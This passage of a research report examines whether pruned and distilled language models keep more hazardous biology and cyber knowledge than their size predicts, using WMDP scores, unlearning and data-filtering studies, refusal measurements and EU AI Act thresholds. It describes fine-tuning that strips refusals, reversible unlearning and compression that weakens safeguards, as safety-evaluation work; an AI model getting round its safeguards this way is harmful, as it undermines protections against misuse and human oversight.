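Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured factual recall in *Predictable Confabulations* by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against online catalogues. The score, from 0 to 1, combines a reference's accuracy with its relevance to the topic.

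Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four authors tested it against human raters. Its results matched the raters' judgements in 94 percent of cases, and it never accepted an invented reference as real.

For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size alone explains 42 percent of the variation, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60 percent.

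The curve gives a prediction for the central example at different levels of obscurity.

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | Predicted at 8B | Predicted at 4.5B | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8,504,910 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 28% |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 30% |

The smaller model loses the most knowledge in absolute terms about the common topic, but a larger share of its knowledge about the rare ones. By this formula, the cut has the same effect as making every topic about 6.4 times rarer in the literature.

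Smith and colleagues also counted citations to the papers each model recalled correctly. Small models recalled mostly famous papers, while larger ones recalled more obscure papers too. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Their fitted slope implies a median of about 3,000 for an ordinary model with 4.5 billion parameters. A median near 2,400 for a derived model of that size would be some evidence that it had inherited rare knowledge, but the spread between models is again too wide for one such result to be conclusive.

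Model families differ even more here than in Li's test. Llama models consistently score above the overall trend, and Gemma and Qwen models score below it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, about as well as the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, while Qwen3 8B, with its thinking mode off, scored 0.05. Within each of the four families, size explains 74 to 94 percent of the variation, though each fit uses only three to six models.

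A model pruned from Llama could therefore look exceptionally knowledgeable beside a Qwen model of the same size only because it came from Llama. Llama 3.2 1B, the only derived model in the study, scored 0.08, slightly above the curve's prediction of about 0.05. But its score is so near the bottom of the scale that the difference means little. Only 22 of its 215 references were verifiable, and eight of its nine references on political science were the same book with different years.

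The two tests also give conflicting results for particular models. Smith and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 70B well above Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.61 against 0.45, while Li scored Llama 3.1 lower, at 52 percent against 57. The results differ more for Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. Hermes did better than the original in the reference test, but the two Hermes models in Li's test scored 13 and 20 points below the line.

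The prompts probably explain some of this. Smith and colleagues told the model to give ten references without commentary, whereas Li invited it to admit ignorance when asking about researchers. The Hermes models declined most of Li's harder questions. So a developer's choices about when a model should refuse can change its score by several times the 4 points at issue in the central example.

### Comparisons that could detect retained facts

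The general line is too imprecise for a moderate cut, so a derived model has to be compared directly with its source. Both models should answer the same questions, with the same prompt and thinking mode off. Base models are preferable because they have had no refusal training. With Li's questions, chance would typically shift the gap between two such models by no more than about 1.1 points, so a 4-point gap would be easy to detect.

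That comparison shows how much factual knowledge pruning and retraining removed. It doesn't show whether the derived model has more of it than its size predicts, because the expected loss still comes from a line fitted across many model families. Testing that also requires a model of the same size trained from scratch on the source model's data.

Such a model is expensive to make for a single experiment, so it's much cheaper to choose a source whose developer has already trained several sizes on the same text, and prune the larger model to the size of a smaller one. Xia and colleagues did this with LLaMA 13B and 7B and found that recovery was uneven across domains. However, they measured how well the models predicted text, and nobody appears to have tested such a pair on Li's questions.

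A derived model may have learned some of its facts from the retraining text after pruning, so the comparison must also control for that text. The simplest way is to train the from-scratch model on the same extra text with the same teacher. If the derived model still answers more questions correctly, the advantage must come from the weights it inherited.

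## Testing whether a derived model knows more hazardous material than its size predicts

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly answers 72 percent of the biology questions in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 4B Instruct correctly answers 64 percent. If someone pruned Llama to roughly Gemma's size, a score near 72 percent would suggest that the pruned model had kept more hazardous knowledge than its size predicts, while a score near 64 percent would look ordinary for its size.

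A brief search found no published WMDP scores for pruned models, though some may exist, since researchers use the test widely. Without those scores, there is nothing to compare with a size baseline, so the evidence discussed here is indirect.

### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, as published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants first worked out what an attacker would need to know. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so they wrote questions about precursors, neighbouring topics and components of those facts.

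Experts also removed questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two open models, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, a form of training meant to remove particular knowledge. This is useful evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, though from only two models.

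Many of the public questions are harmless by themselves. One asks what an influenza virus's polymerase does, which any virology textbook explains. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model knows a lot about the surrounding science than that it knows the dangerous details.

Guessing among four choices gives 25 percent, but a model can score much higher without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, showed three larger models the answer choices for the biology questions but not the questions. The models still picked the right answer 50 to 55 percent of the time, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues call the other 868 questions "robust". They also made a version that hides the choices from the model and tests which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

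| Model | All biology questions | The 405 guessable ones | The 868 robust ones | Choices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| O'Brien's own 6.9B model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |

Gemma 3 4B beats O'Brien's larger model by 8 points on the full set but only ties with it when the choices are hidden, so much of its lead probably comes from skill at multiple-choice tests. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share pretrained weights and differ only in post-training, yet Llama is 3 points ahead on the full set and Tulu is 3.5 points ahead with the choices hidden. Post-training could easily cause differences of that size between a source model and a derived one.

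Compression may make the guessing problem worse. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, found that compressed versions of BERT, an older language model, relied too heavily on shortcuts and did poorly on harder examples. If newer models do the same, a derived model could keep a good WMDP score mainly through the 405 guessable questions, so the robust questions give a better comparison.

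WMDP scores also rise with general ability. On an early version of the test, Yi 34B scored 10.8 points higher than Zephyr 7B on biology and 14.4 points higher on MMLU, but only 2.9 points higher on cybersecurity. If those two models were typical, cutting a model from 8 to 4.5 billion parameters would lower its biology score by about 4 points and its cybersecurity score by about 1. Two models from different developers are far too few for a size baseline, but the comparison suggests that a moderate cut in size wouldn't show up in the cybersecurity score, where sampling error alone is about 1 point. Sampling error is about 2.5 points on the chemistry part, which is much shorter.

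WMDP measures something besides general ability. Unlearning lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score from 65.5 to 29.3, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. Evaluators should therefore compare a derived model that has an unusually high WMDP score with models that have similar general scores, as well as with models of similar size.

### Harder tests and help to novices

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that only four of the eight AI companies they examined had published anything about testing their models for biological risks. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz and consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because it tests troubleshooting of laboratory work, including problems that require practical knowledge missing from textbooks. Expert virologists with internet access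 averaged only 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. Another test, LAB-Bench, covers general research tasks such as interpreting figures and finding errors in protocols.

By mid-2025, leading models were scoring near the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench and above the expert average on the virology test. WMDP may still be the more useful test for a model with 4.5 billion parameters. The models in the table above score far below the maximum on it, whereas the virology test may be so hard that a small model and its source both score near the bottom. Many of the virology questions also include images, which a text-only model can't process.

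None of these scores directly measures how much a model would help a novice. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. Ho and Berg draw the same distinction for biological benchmarks in general. An attacker also needs hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, neither of which a written test can measure.

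Ho and Berg think the tests leave open how large the risk is, and that measuring it would require trials in which people do physical laboratory work. If a derived model scored a few points above the baseline for its size, that would be evidence that it had kept extra knowledge, but it wouldn't show how much more the model could help a novice.

### The case for extra knowledge

The most direct reason to expect a derived model to know more hazardous material than its size predicts is that it starts with copies of its source's weights. This is presumably why the Puzzle model that Nvidia built using only Project Gutenberg books kept so much scientific knowledge.

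The source model has also usually been trained on far more text than a developer's budget would allow for a new small model. O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on 550 billion tokens, scored 14.5 points lower on WMDP biology than OLMo 2 7B, which is almost the same size but had much more training. That gap is several times the 4 points suggested above for a cut from 8 to 4.5 billion parameters. A model derived from Llama 3.1 could therefore seem exceptionally knowledgeable compared with a lightly trained model of its size, but ordinary compared with a heavily trained one.

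*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) provides the closest evidence on derived models. It tested both of Nvidia's 4.5-billion-parameter Llama derivatives alongside the 8-billion-parameter original.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Depth-pruned | Width-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.0 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 53.5 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| A smaller MMLU, English version | 69.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
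| The same, average of all languages | 56.0 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 33.3 | 27.8 | 25.3 |

Both derived models kept most of the knowledge that MMLU tests in English. The depth-pruned model nearly tied its source, but it probably lost more than that result suggests, since Nvidia had measured a gap of almost 7 points between the base models. The graduate-level science test is weak evidence of what either model lost, because it has only 198 questions and guessing scores 25 percent.

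The derived model may also gain extra knowledge from the teacher, which assigns probabilities even to rare technical terms that appear at most once in the retraining text.

For exact passages, however, the effect seems weak. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million short web texts. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same texts, one by distillation from the teacher and one by ordinary training. Given the first 50 tokens of a text, the teacher reproduced the next 50 exactly in 0.33 percent of cases, the ordinary small model in 0.17 percent and the distilled one in 0.07 percent.

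The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the ordinary small model hadn't, and the distilled model memorised only 18 of them. Two other model families showed the same pattern. The distilled model was still slightly better than the ordinary small model at predicting new text, so it had learned something useful from the teacher.

These results apply only partly to derived models. Reciting 50 tokens is much harder than choosing the right answer to a question, and a model can know a fact without remembering any sentence that states it. Borkar and colleagues also found that higher temperatures reduce memorisation, and they used a temperature of 2, while Nvidia used 1. Their experiment suggests that a student learns little rare text from a teacher's probabilities. Most importantly, though, the student in that experiment started from its own pretrained weights, so the experiment didn't test what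 a model retains when its weights are copied from the teacher.

### The case against

The derived Llama model can store far fewer facts than its source, and in the earlier test of obscure facts, derived models mostly lost the facts their sources had only partly learned. Llama 3.1 8B has learned only part of the WMDP biology material, since its score falls to 46 percent when the answer choices are hidden. If hazardous details behave like other partly learned facts, a large reduction in size should remove many of them.

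Retraining text may also contain too little of the subject to restore what was lost, depending on how broadly the subject is defined. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 8.4 percent of their web documents. At the same rate, Nvidia's 94 billion retraining tokens would include roughly 8 billion tokens of flagged text. Most of that would be ordinary biology and medicine, because the filter is designed to flag more than necessary. Retraining on general text probably does a lot to restore the background science that WMDP tests, but much less to restore specialised details.

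The drop in other languages loosely fits this account. Both derived models kept over 90 percent of the source's score on the English questions but only about 76 percent of its average over all languages. This may be because the retraining text contained relatively little non-English material. If so, scores might also drop on subjects that the text covers thinly.

A rough projection shows how little the indirect evidence settles. Subtracting the 25 points due to guessing leaves Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 47.4 points on the full set of biology questions. In Nvidia's own tests, the width-pruned model kept 88 percent of the source's MMLU score above chance. If it kept the same share on WMDP, it would score

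25 + 0.88 × 47.4 = 66.7 percent.

But Llama 3.2 3B kept only about 61 percent of its source's score on moderately obscure facts (31 percent correct, against 51). At that rate, the WMDP score would be

25 + 0.61 × 47.4 = 53.9 percent.

The first figure is above Gemma 3 4B Instruct's 64 percent, and the second is well below it. The second is probably too low, because Llama 3.2 3B is smaller than Nvidia's derivative. Even so, one could argue for either an excess or a deficit by choosing which test WMDP resembles more.

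### Whether filtering the text keeps knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from random weights on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from specialised biology papers. For a third, they used a gentler filter in the last stage of training, with a small classifier to pick out flagged documents that could be kept.

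| Training text | All biology questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Gentler filter | 41.2 | 33.9 |

With the choices hidden, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice with the format raised scores on the robust questions by about 2 points for both the unfiltered model and the one with the gentler filter, so the gap between them remained.

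The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining could withstand. When O'Brien and colleagues instead continued training on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' biology scores did not rise, while one of the safeguards added after pretraining soon stopped working.

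That last comparison matters for derived models because they are retrained on many billions of tokens of mostly unrelated text. If a source model still holds the knowledge and later training merely suppresses it, retraining could weaken the suppression. If the source never learned the material, the derived model can't get it from the source's weights or probabilities and could learn it only from the retraining text. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone included in the prompt.

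Filtering the source model's pretraining text should work much better than filtering only the retraining text. O'Brien and colleagues' models started from random weights, so the filter covered everything they learned from. If a developer filters only the retraining text, the pruned model still starts with weights trained on unfiltered text. The Gutenberg experiment and Xia and colleagues' pruning of LLaMA both suggest that leaving a subject out of part of the process doesn't reliably remove it.

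Unlearning often hides an ability without erasing it, so a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues trained students with random initial weights to match the outputs of a teacher model that had been through unlearning. The students acquired the teacher's other abilities, and the unwanted one was much harder to restore in them than in the teacher.

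This result does not carry over directly to a pruned student, because the student's copied weights may still contain the hidden ability. Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights before distillation. More noise made the unlearning harder to reverse, but repairing the model then took more compute. Pruning also damages the weights, but it is designed to spare the parts that contribute most to the model's output. I expect a pruned student to fall between a full copy and a fresh student in how hard the hidden ability is to recover, but nobody seems to have measured where.

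Shared weights may also help knowledge or habits pass between models through text that never mentions them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the original model came to favour owls after being fine-tuned on those numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. In a small experiment, a student model learned to classify images of digits by matching teacher outputs unrelated to the digit classes, again only when the two shared starting weights.

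The proposed explanation is that when a student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs on almost any input also moves its weights towards the teacher's. A pruned student shares its remaining weights with its teacher, so such a transfer is plausible. But pruning also changes the student's shape, which the mathematical argument doesn't cover, and a fondness for owls is much simpler than a body of technical knowledge. If the effect extends to pruned models, removing a subject from the retraining text would be even less reliable than it already appears.

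### Refusals are a separate matter

A model can refuse a dangerous question that it could answer correctly. This problem affected the earlier test of obscure facts, but WMDP largely avoids it because the scoring program checks only which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so the model has no way to decline.

Von Rad and colleagues measured how often several compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B refused requests for help with misuse.

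| Version | Misuse refusal score |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 |
| Quantized to 4 bits (two methods) | 87.1 and 88.7 |
| Half the individual weights set to zero (two methods) | 77.9 and 80.1 |
| Two of every four weights set to zero (two methods) | 59.5 and 68.3 |
| Nvidia's depth-pruned model | 36.0 |
| Nvidia's width-pruned model | 35.6 |

Quantization left refusals intact, and removing weights from the finished assistant reduced them somewhat. Nvidia's two models scored far lower, but that doesn't show that pruning destroyed their refusals, because Nvidia had pruned Meta's base model, which had no safety training. Von Rad and colleagues don't say clearly whether they tested Nvidia's base checkpoints or versions tuned to follow instructions. Base checkpoints seem more likely, since both models scored only about half as high as Meta's assistant on an instruction-following test. Nvidia's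 tuned version had nearly matched that assistant on a similar test.

The combined safety score hides most of this drop. It is 86 percent of the original's for the depth-pruned model, although misuse refusal fell to 41 percent of its original level. The score averages three ratios:

(87.9 / 87.0 + 66.5 / 57.0 + 36.0 / 87.0) / 3 = 0.86

The first ratio is for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The second is for avoiding needless caution with harmless requests, so a model that rarely refuses anything would do well on it.

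The jailbreak figures are also less reliable than the misuse figures. In a small check, the automatic grader matched human labels on all 13 misuse examples but on only 8 of 13 jailbreak examples. Some unrelated models also have jailbreak scores that are identical to two decimal places, which may indicate copying errors.

Von Rad and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and compression method and found essentially no relation between how much general performance a model kept and how much of its safety score it kept (rank correlation −0.04). A derived model's good MMLU results are therefore no evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

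Distilling from a cautious teacher doesn't guarantee a cautious student either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. The share of unsafe answers on a separate test rose for all three:

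| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The increase for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the harm to responses that discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing, and removing those responses reduced or reversed the harm. None of the students was a pruned model, and all of them learned from written answers rather than probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite another study in which distilling from probabilities weakened safety more.

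Some evidence suggests that refusals and knowledge are also separate inside the model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, report that compliance with harmful requests depends on a small, separable set of weights, while factual knowledge can't be isolated in the same way. An evaluator should therefore report a derived model's knowledge and refusals separately. A model that knows slightly less than its source but almost never refuses could be more useful to an attacker than its source.

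### An experiment that could settle it

The models from *Deep Ignorance* would be good sources for a direct test, because O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture, along with the training text. A research group could prune the 6.9-billion-parameter models to about 3.5 billion parameters and retrain each pruned model on 50 billion tokens. It could then train models of the same shape from random weights, using the same teacher and number of tokens. Half the runs would use text that includes the hazardous domain, and the other half would use the same text with documents from that domain replaced by others.

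Those four runs would separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the text. Two more runs, with the filtered model as the teacher, would help show how the hazardous knowledge reaches the derived model. The group would also train a size baseline from scratch on the source's original 550 billion tokens, then retrain it in the same way as the others.

The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works. They represent percentages on the 868 robust questions.

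| Run | Starting weights | Teacher | Domain in retraining text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pruned from the unfiltered model | Unfiltered | Yes | 41 |
| B | Pruned from the unfiltered model | Unfiltered | No | 39 |
| C | Random | Unfiltered | Yes | 33 |
| D | Random | Unfiltered | No | 30 |
| E | Pruned from the filtered model | Filtered | No | 34 |
| F | Random | Filtered | No | 29 |
| G | Small model trained on the source's text | Unfiltered | Yes | 38 |

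In this example, the pruned weights add 8 points when the retraining text includes the domain (A − C) and 9 when it doesn't (B − D). Removing the domain from the text lowers the score by only 2 points for the pruned model and 3 for the random one. Filtering that text would therefore have done little to keep the knowledge out.

The pruned weights also improve general ability, which helps on any test, so the 9 points are not all hazardous knowledge. Comparing B with E largely removes that advantage, because both models start from pruned weights and only one of the source models had seen the domain. B and E differ by 5 points. D and F, which both start from random weights and have different teachers but are otherwise the same, differ by 1 point. If the effects add up, about 1 of the 5 points came through the teacher's probabilities and the other 4 through the copied weights.

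Comparing A with G tests whether the derived model knows more than its size predicts. The derived model, A, scores 3 points higher than G and 8 points higher than C, the randomly initialised model with the same retraining budget. C is a poor size baseline because it has seen less than a tenth as much text as G. An evaluator who used C would conclude that pruning had preserved a lot of extra knowledge, when most of the 8-point gap came from how little training C had received.

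Three points would not be conclusive. If one model is right and the other wrong on about 30 percent of the questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 / 868) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The experiment would reliably detect a true excess of about 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance in training, and hiding the answer choices would help rule out better guessing as the cause. A source model with more domain knowledge would also help, because O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scores only about 9 points higher on these questions than the filtered ones.

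Under the same assumptions as the earlier cost estimates, the seven runs would take about 16,500 GPU-hours and cost about $50,000. That is slightly more computing time than O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models.

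## Deciding whether a derived model needs its own safety assessment

When Meta pruned Llama 3.1 to make Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, it didn't repeat its study of whether the models could help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. In the model card, Meta reasons that the new models are smaller and less capable than the Llama 3.1 models it had studied, so the earlier results apply to them. That reasoning often holds, but whether it does depends on how the developer made the smaller model.

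### When the source's assessment is enough

A derived model's knowledge comes from the weights it inherits, the teacher's probabilities and the retraining text. If the source is also the teacher, and the text adds little that the source hadn't learned, the derived model should contain no more knowledge than its source. On Li's test of obscure facts, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama-Nemotron Super all scored well below their sources. Someone who can run the source would gain no knowledge by switching to the smaller model, so a good assessment of the source sets an upper limit for both models.

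That limit is valid only if the assessors measured what the source model can do when it doesn't refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. On one set of long-form biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training to remove the refusals and improve its biology skills, it beat the human experts. An evaluator who took the zero as an upper limit would badly underestimate a derived model that had lost its refusals.

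Some derived models outperform their sources because they also learn from other data. Nvidia's pruned Mistral NeMo beat its teacher at programming, which Nvidia attributes to the text used for retraining. A developer who retrained a model on a lot of virology or security text could likewise increase its hazardous knowledge, even unintentionally.

A second, stronger teacher can have a larger effect. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, trained partly on DeepSeek-R1's answers, far outscored its source, Llama 3.1 405B, on graduate-level science. Meta's tests of the source are therefore not enough to determine how much Ultra might help an attacker. Reinforcement learning can also make a derived model more capable than its source, as it probably did for Nvidia's 88-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss.

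Pruning didn't cause any of these gains. Giving the full-size source the same extra training would probably have produced a stronger model than the pruned one. Extra training is therefore a better reason than smaller size for a new assessment.

### What a smaller model changes

The usual worry about a smaller derived model is that more people can run it. The table gives the memory, in gigabytes, that Llama 3.1 8B and Nvidia's two derivatives need for a text of 8,192 tokens. Weights take two bytes per parameter at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, ignoring the small overhead of 4-bit formats. The cache takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, as in Nemotron Nano 2.

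| | Llama 3.1 8B | Width-pruned | Depth-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 16.06 | 9.02 | 9.08 |
| Cache | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| Total at 16 bits | 17.13 | 10.09 | 9.62 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 4.02 | 2.26 | 2.27 |
| Total with 4-bit weights | 5.09 | 3.33 | 2.81 |

A graphics card with 12 GB of memory can run either derivative at 16 bits but not the source. However, anyone can quantize the source to about 5 GB, half of what the derivatives need at 16 bits, so pruning matters mainly for devices with 3 to 5 GB to spare, such as phones. Quantization also reduces the need to prune larger models. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take about 35 GB and fit on the single H100 for which Nvidia designed Super. A moderate cut therefore widens access less than the parameter counts suggest.

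Derived models also answer faster, so an attacker could ask each question many times, but repeated asking may not make up for lost ability. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer repeatedly and took the most common answer, its scores on two biology tests didn't improve.

The loss of safeguards can be much larger than the change in memory. Nvidia's derivatives of Llama 3.1 scored less than half as high as Meta's assistant on refusing misuse, probably because Nvidia started from the base model. A skilled attacker gains little from this because they can already train a model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero this way without harming its general abilities. People who can't do that training would gain more from a ready-made model that doesn't refuse, but they already have many to choose from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands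 of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Some source models already refuse few harmful requests, so a model derived from them has little refusal behavior to lose. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive-cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A safety assessment of a model derived from GLM-5.2 would mainly need to measure how much hazardous knowledge the smaller model retained.

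### What developers test before release

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a good example of an assessment that could cover derived models, because it estimated what the model could do after hostile modification. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time to train it much further. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on breaking into practice systems in cybersecurity contests.

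Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It also scored lower than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models. The comparison probably understates what those models could do, since the researchers didn't give them the same hostile training.

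OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. The weights of gpt-oss therefore probably hold a normal amount of biological knowledge. The hostile training also used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP would be useless for judging the resulting model or anything pruned from it.

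OpenAI published two sizes of gpt-oss, and the study focuses on the larger because it is more capable. It considers two kinds of tampering, removing refusals and training in dangerous subjects, neither of which makes the model smaller. The study still gives a useful upper limit on the danger from Nvidia's 88-billion-parameter derivative, because Nvidia left the remaining experts' weights unchanged and distilled from the original model, while OpenAI's simulated attacker trained directly on dangerous subjects. This limit will become less reliable over time because developers can now add a second teacher stronger than any available in 2025.

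Casper and colleagues call for more tests of what open models can do after tampering. Their proposal covers modifications other than fine-tuning, so pruning would fit.

Companies that make derived models have published safety tests of a different kind. Nvidia's model card for Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Instruct lists an automated scan for weaknesses such as leaking data, a set of prompts covering 13 categories of unsafe content, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. All three test the assistant's behavior, so they are useful for finding lost refusals, but they don't measure how much the model knows about biology or cyberattacks. For Llama 3.2, Meta carried over its cybersecurity findings as well as its weapons study, on the grounds that Llama 3.1 405B was far more capable. This inference seems sound, because the small models' teachers were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both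 weaker than the largest model Meta had studied.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as a practical indicator of such a change.

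The guidelines suggest estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The table applies the test to two of Nvidia's models. It counts the compute used for distillation and teacher correction for the first model, and for distillation, continued training and reinforcement learning for the second.

| | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama-Nemotron Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Training the source | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
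| One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Nvidia's later training | 8.8 × 10²¹ | about 4.9 × 10²³ |
| Share of the source's compute | 1.2% | about 1.3% |

Under the EU AI Act, Nvidia would have counted as the provider of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B only if it had used about 27 times as much compute on the model. Even then, its duties would have been to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The Act requires risk evaluations only for models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with far fewer.

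Ultra is a harder case. Its source, Llama 3.1 405B, is above the systemic-risk line, and Ultra's science score was more than 30 points higher than its source's, but Nvidia used far less than a third of Meta's compute. Including supervised fine-tuning would raise the figure in the table, but it would still be far below a third. The Commission justifies the test partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies Meta could have foreseen the effect of smaller ones, which seems unrealistic when another company adds a reasoning teacher that didn't exist when Meta released the source. Since the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still consider the change in capability. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes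 judging modified models by changes in behaviour, which would suit a case like Ultra much better.

If the developer can't learn or estimate how much compute the source model took, the European Commission uses a fixed limit, which for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Mistral hasn't published a token count for NeMo, so an outsider who repeated Nvidia's work on it might have to use this limit. Nvidia's whole procedure took about 3.6 × 10²² operations, just above the limit, but leaving out the correction of the teacher brings the total to 2.8 × 10²², just below it. The guidelines exclude the training of a distillation teacher from a related count, so the lower total probably applies.

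A company that prunes its own model is in a different position because the guidelines treat later development by the same provider, including distillation, as part of the original model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout that life, so Meta couldn't drop those duties by releasing a pruned version under a new name. When checking a model against the systemic-risk threshold, providers must also count the compute used to produce any weights they reuse, but not the compute used to train a distillation teacher. A pruned model's total therefore includes its source's compute, while the total for a student that starts from random weights doesn't, even if both learn from the same teacher.

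The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the guidelines aren't legally binding. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025, such as the source model for Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, have until August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new guidance on general-purpose models among the changes of mid-2026, so a developer close to a threshold should check the latest text.

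### California and New York

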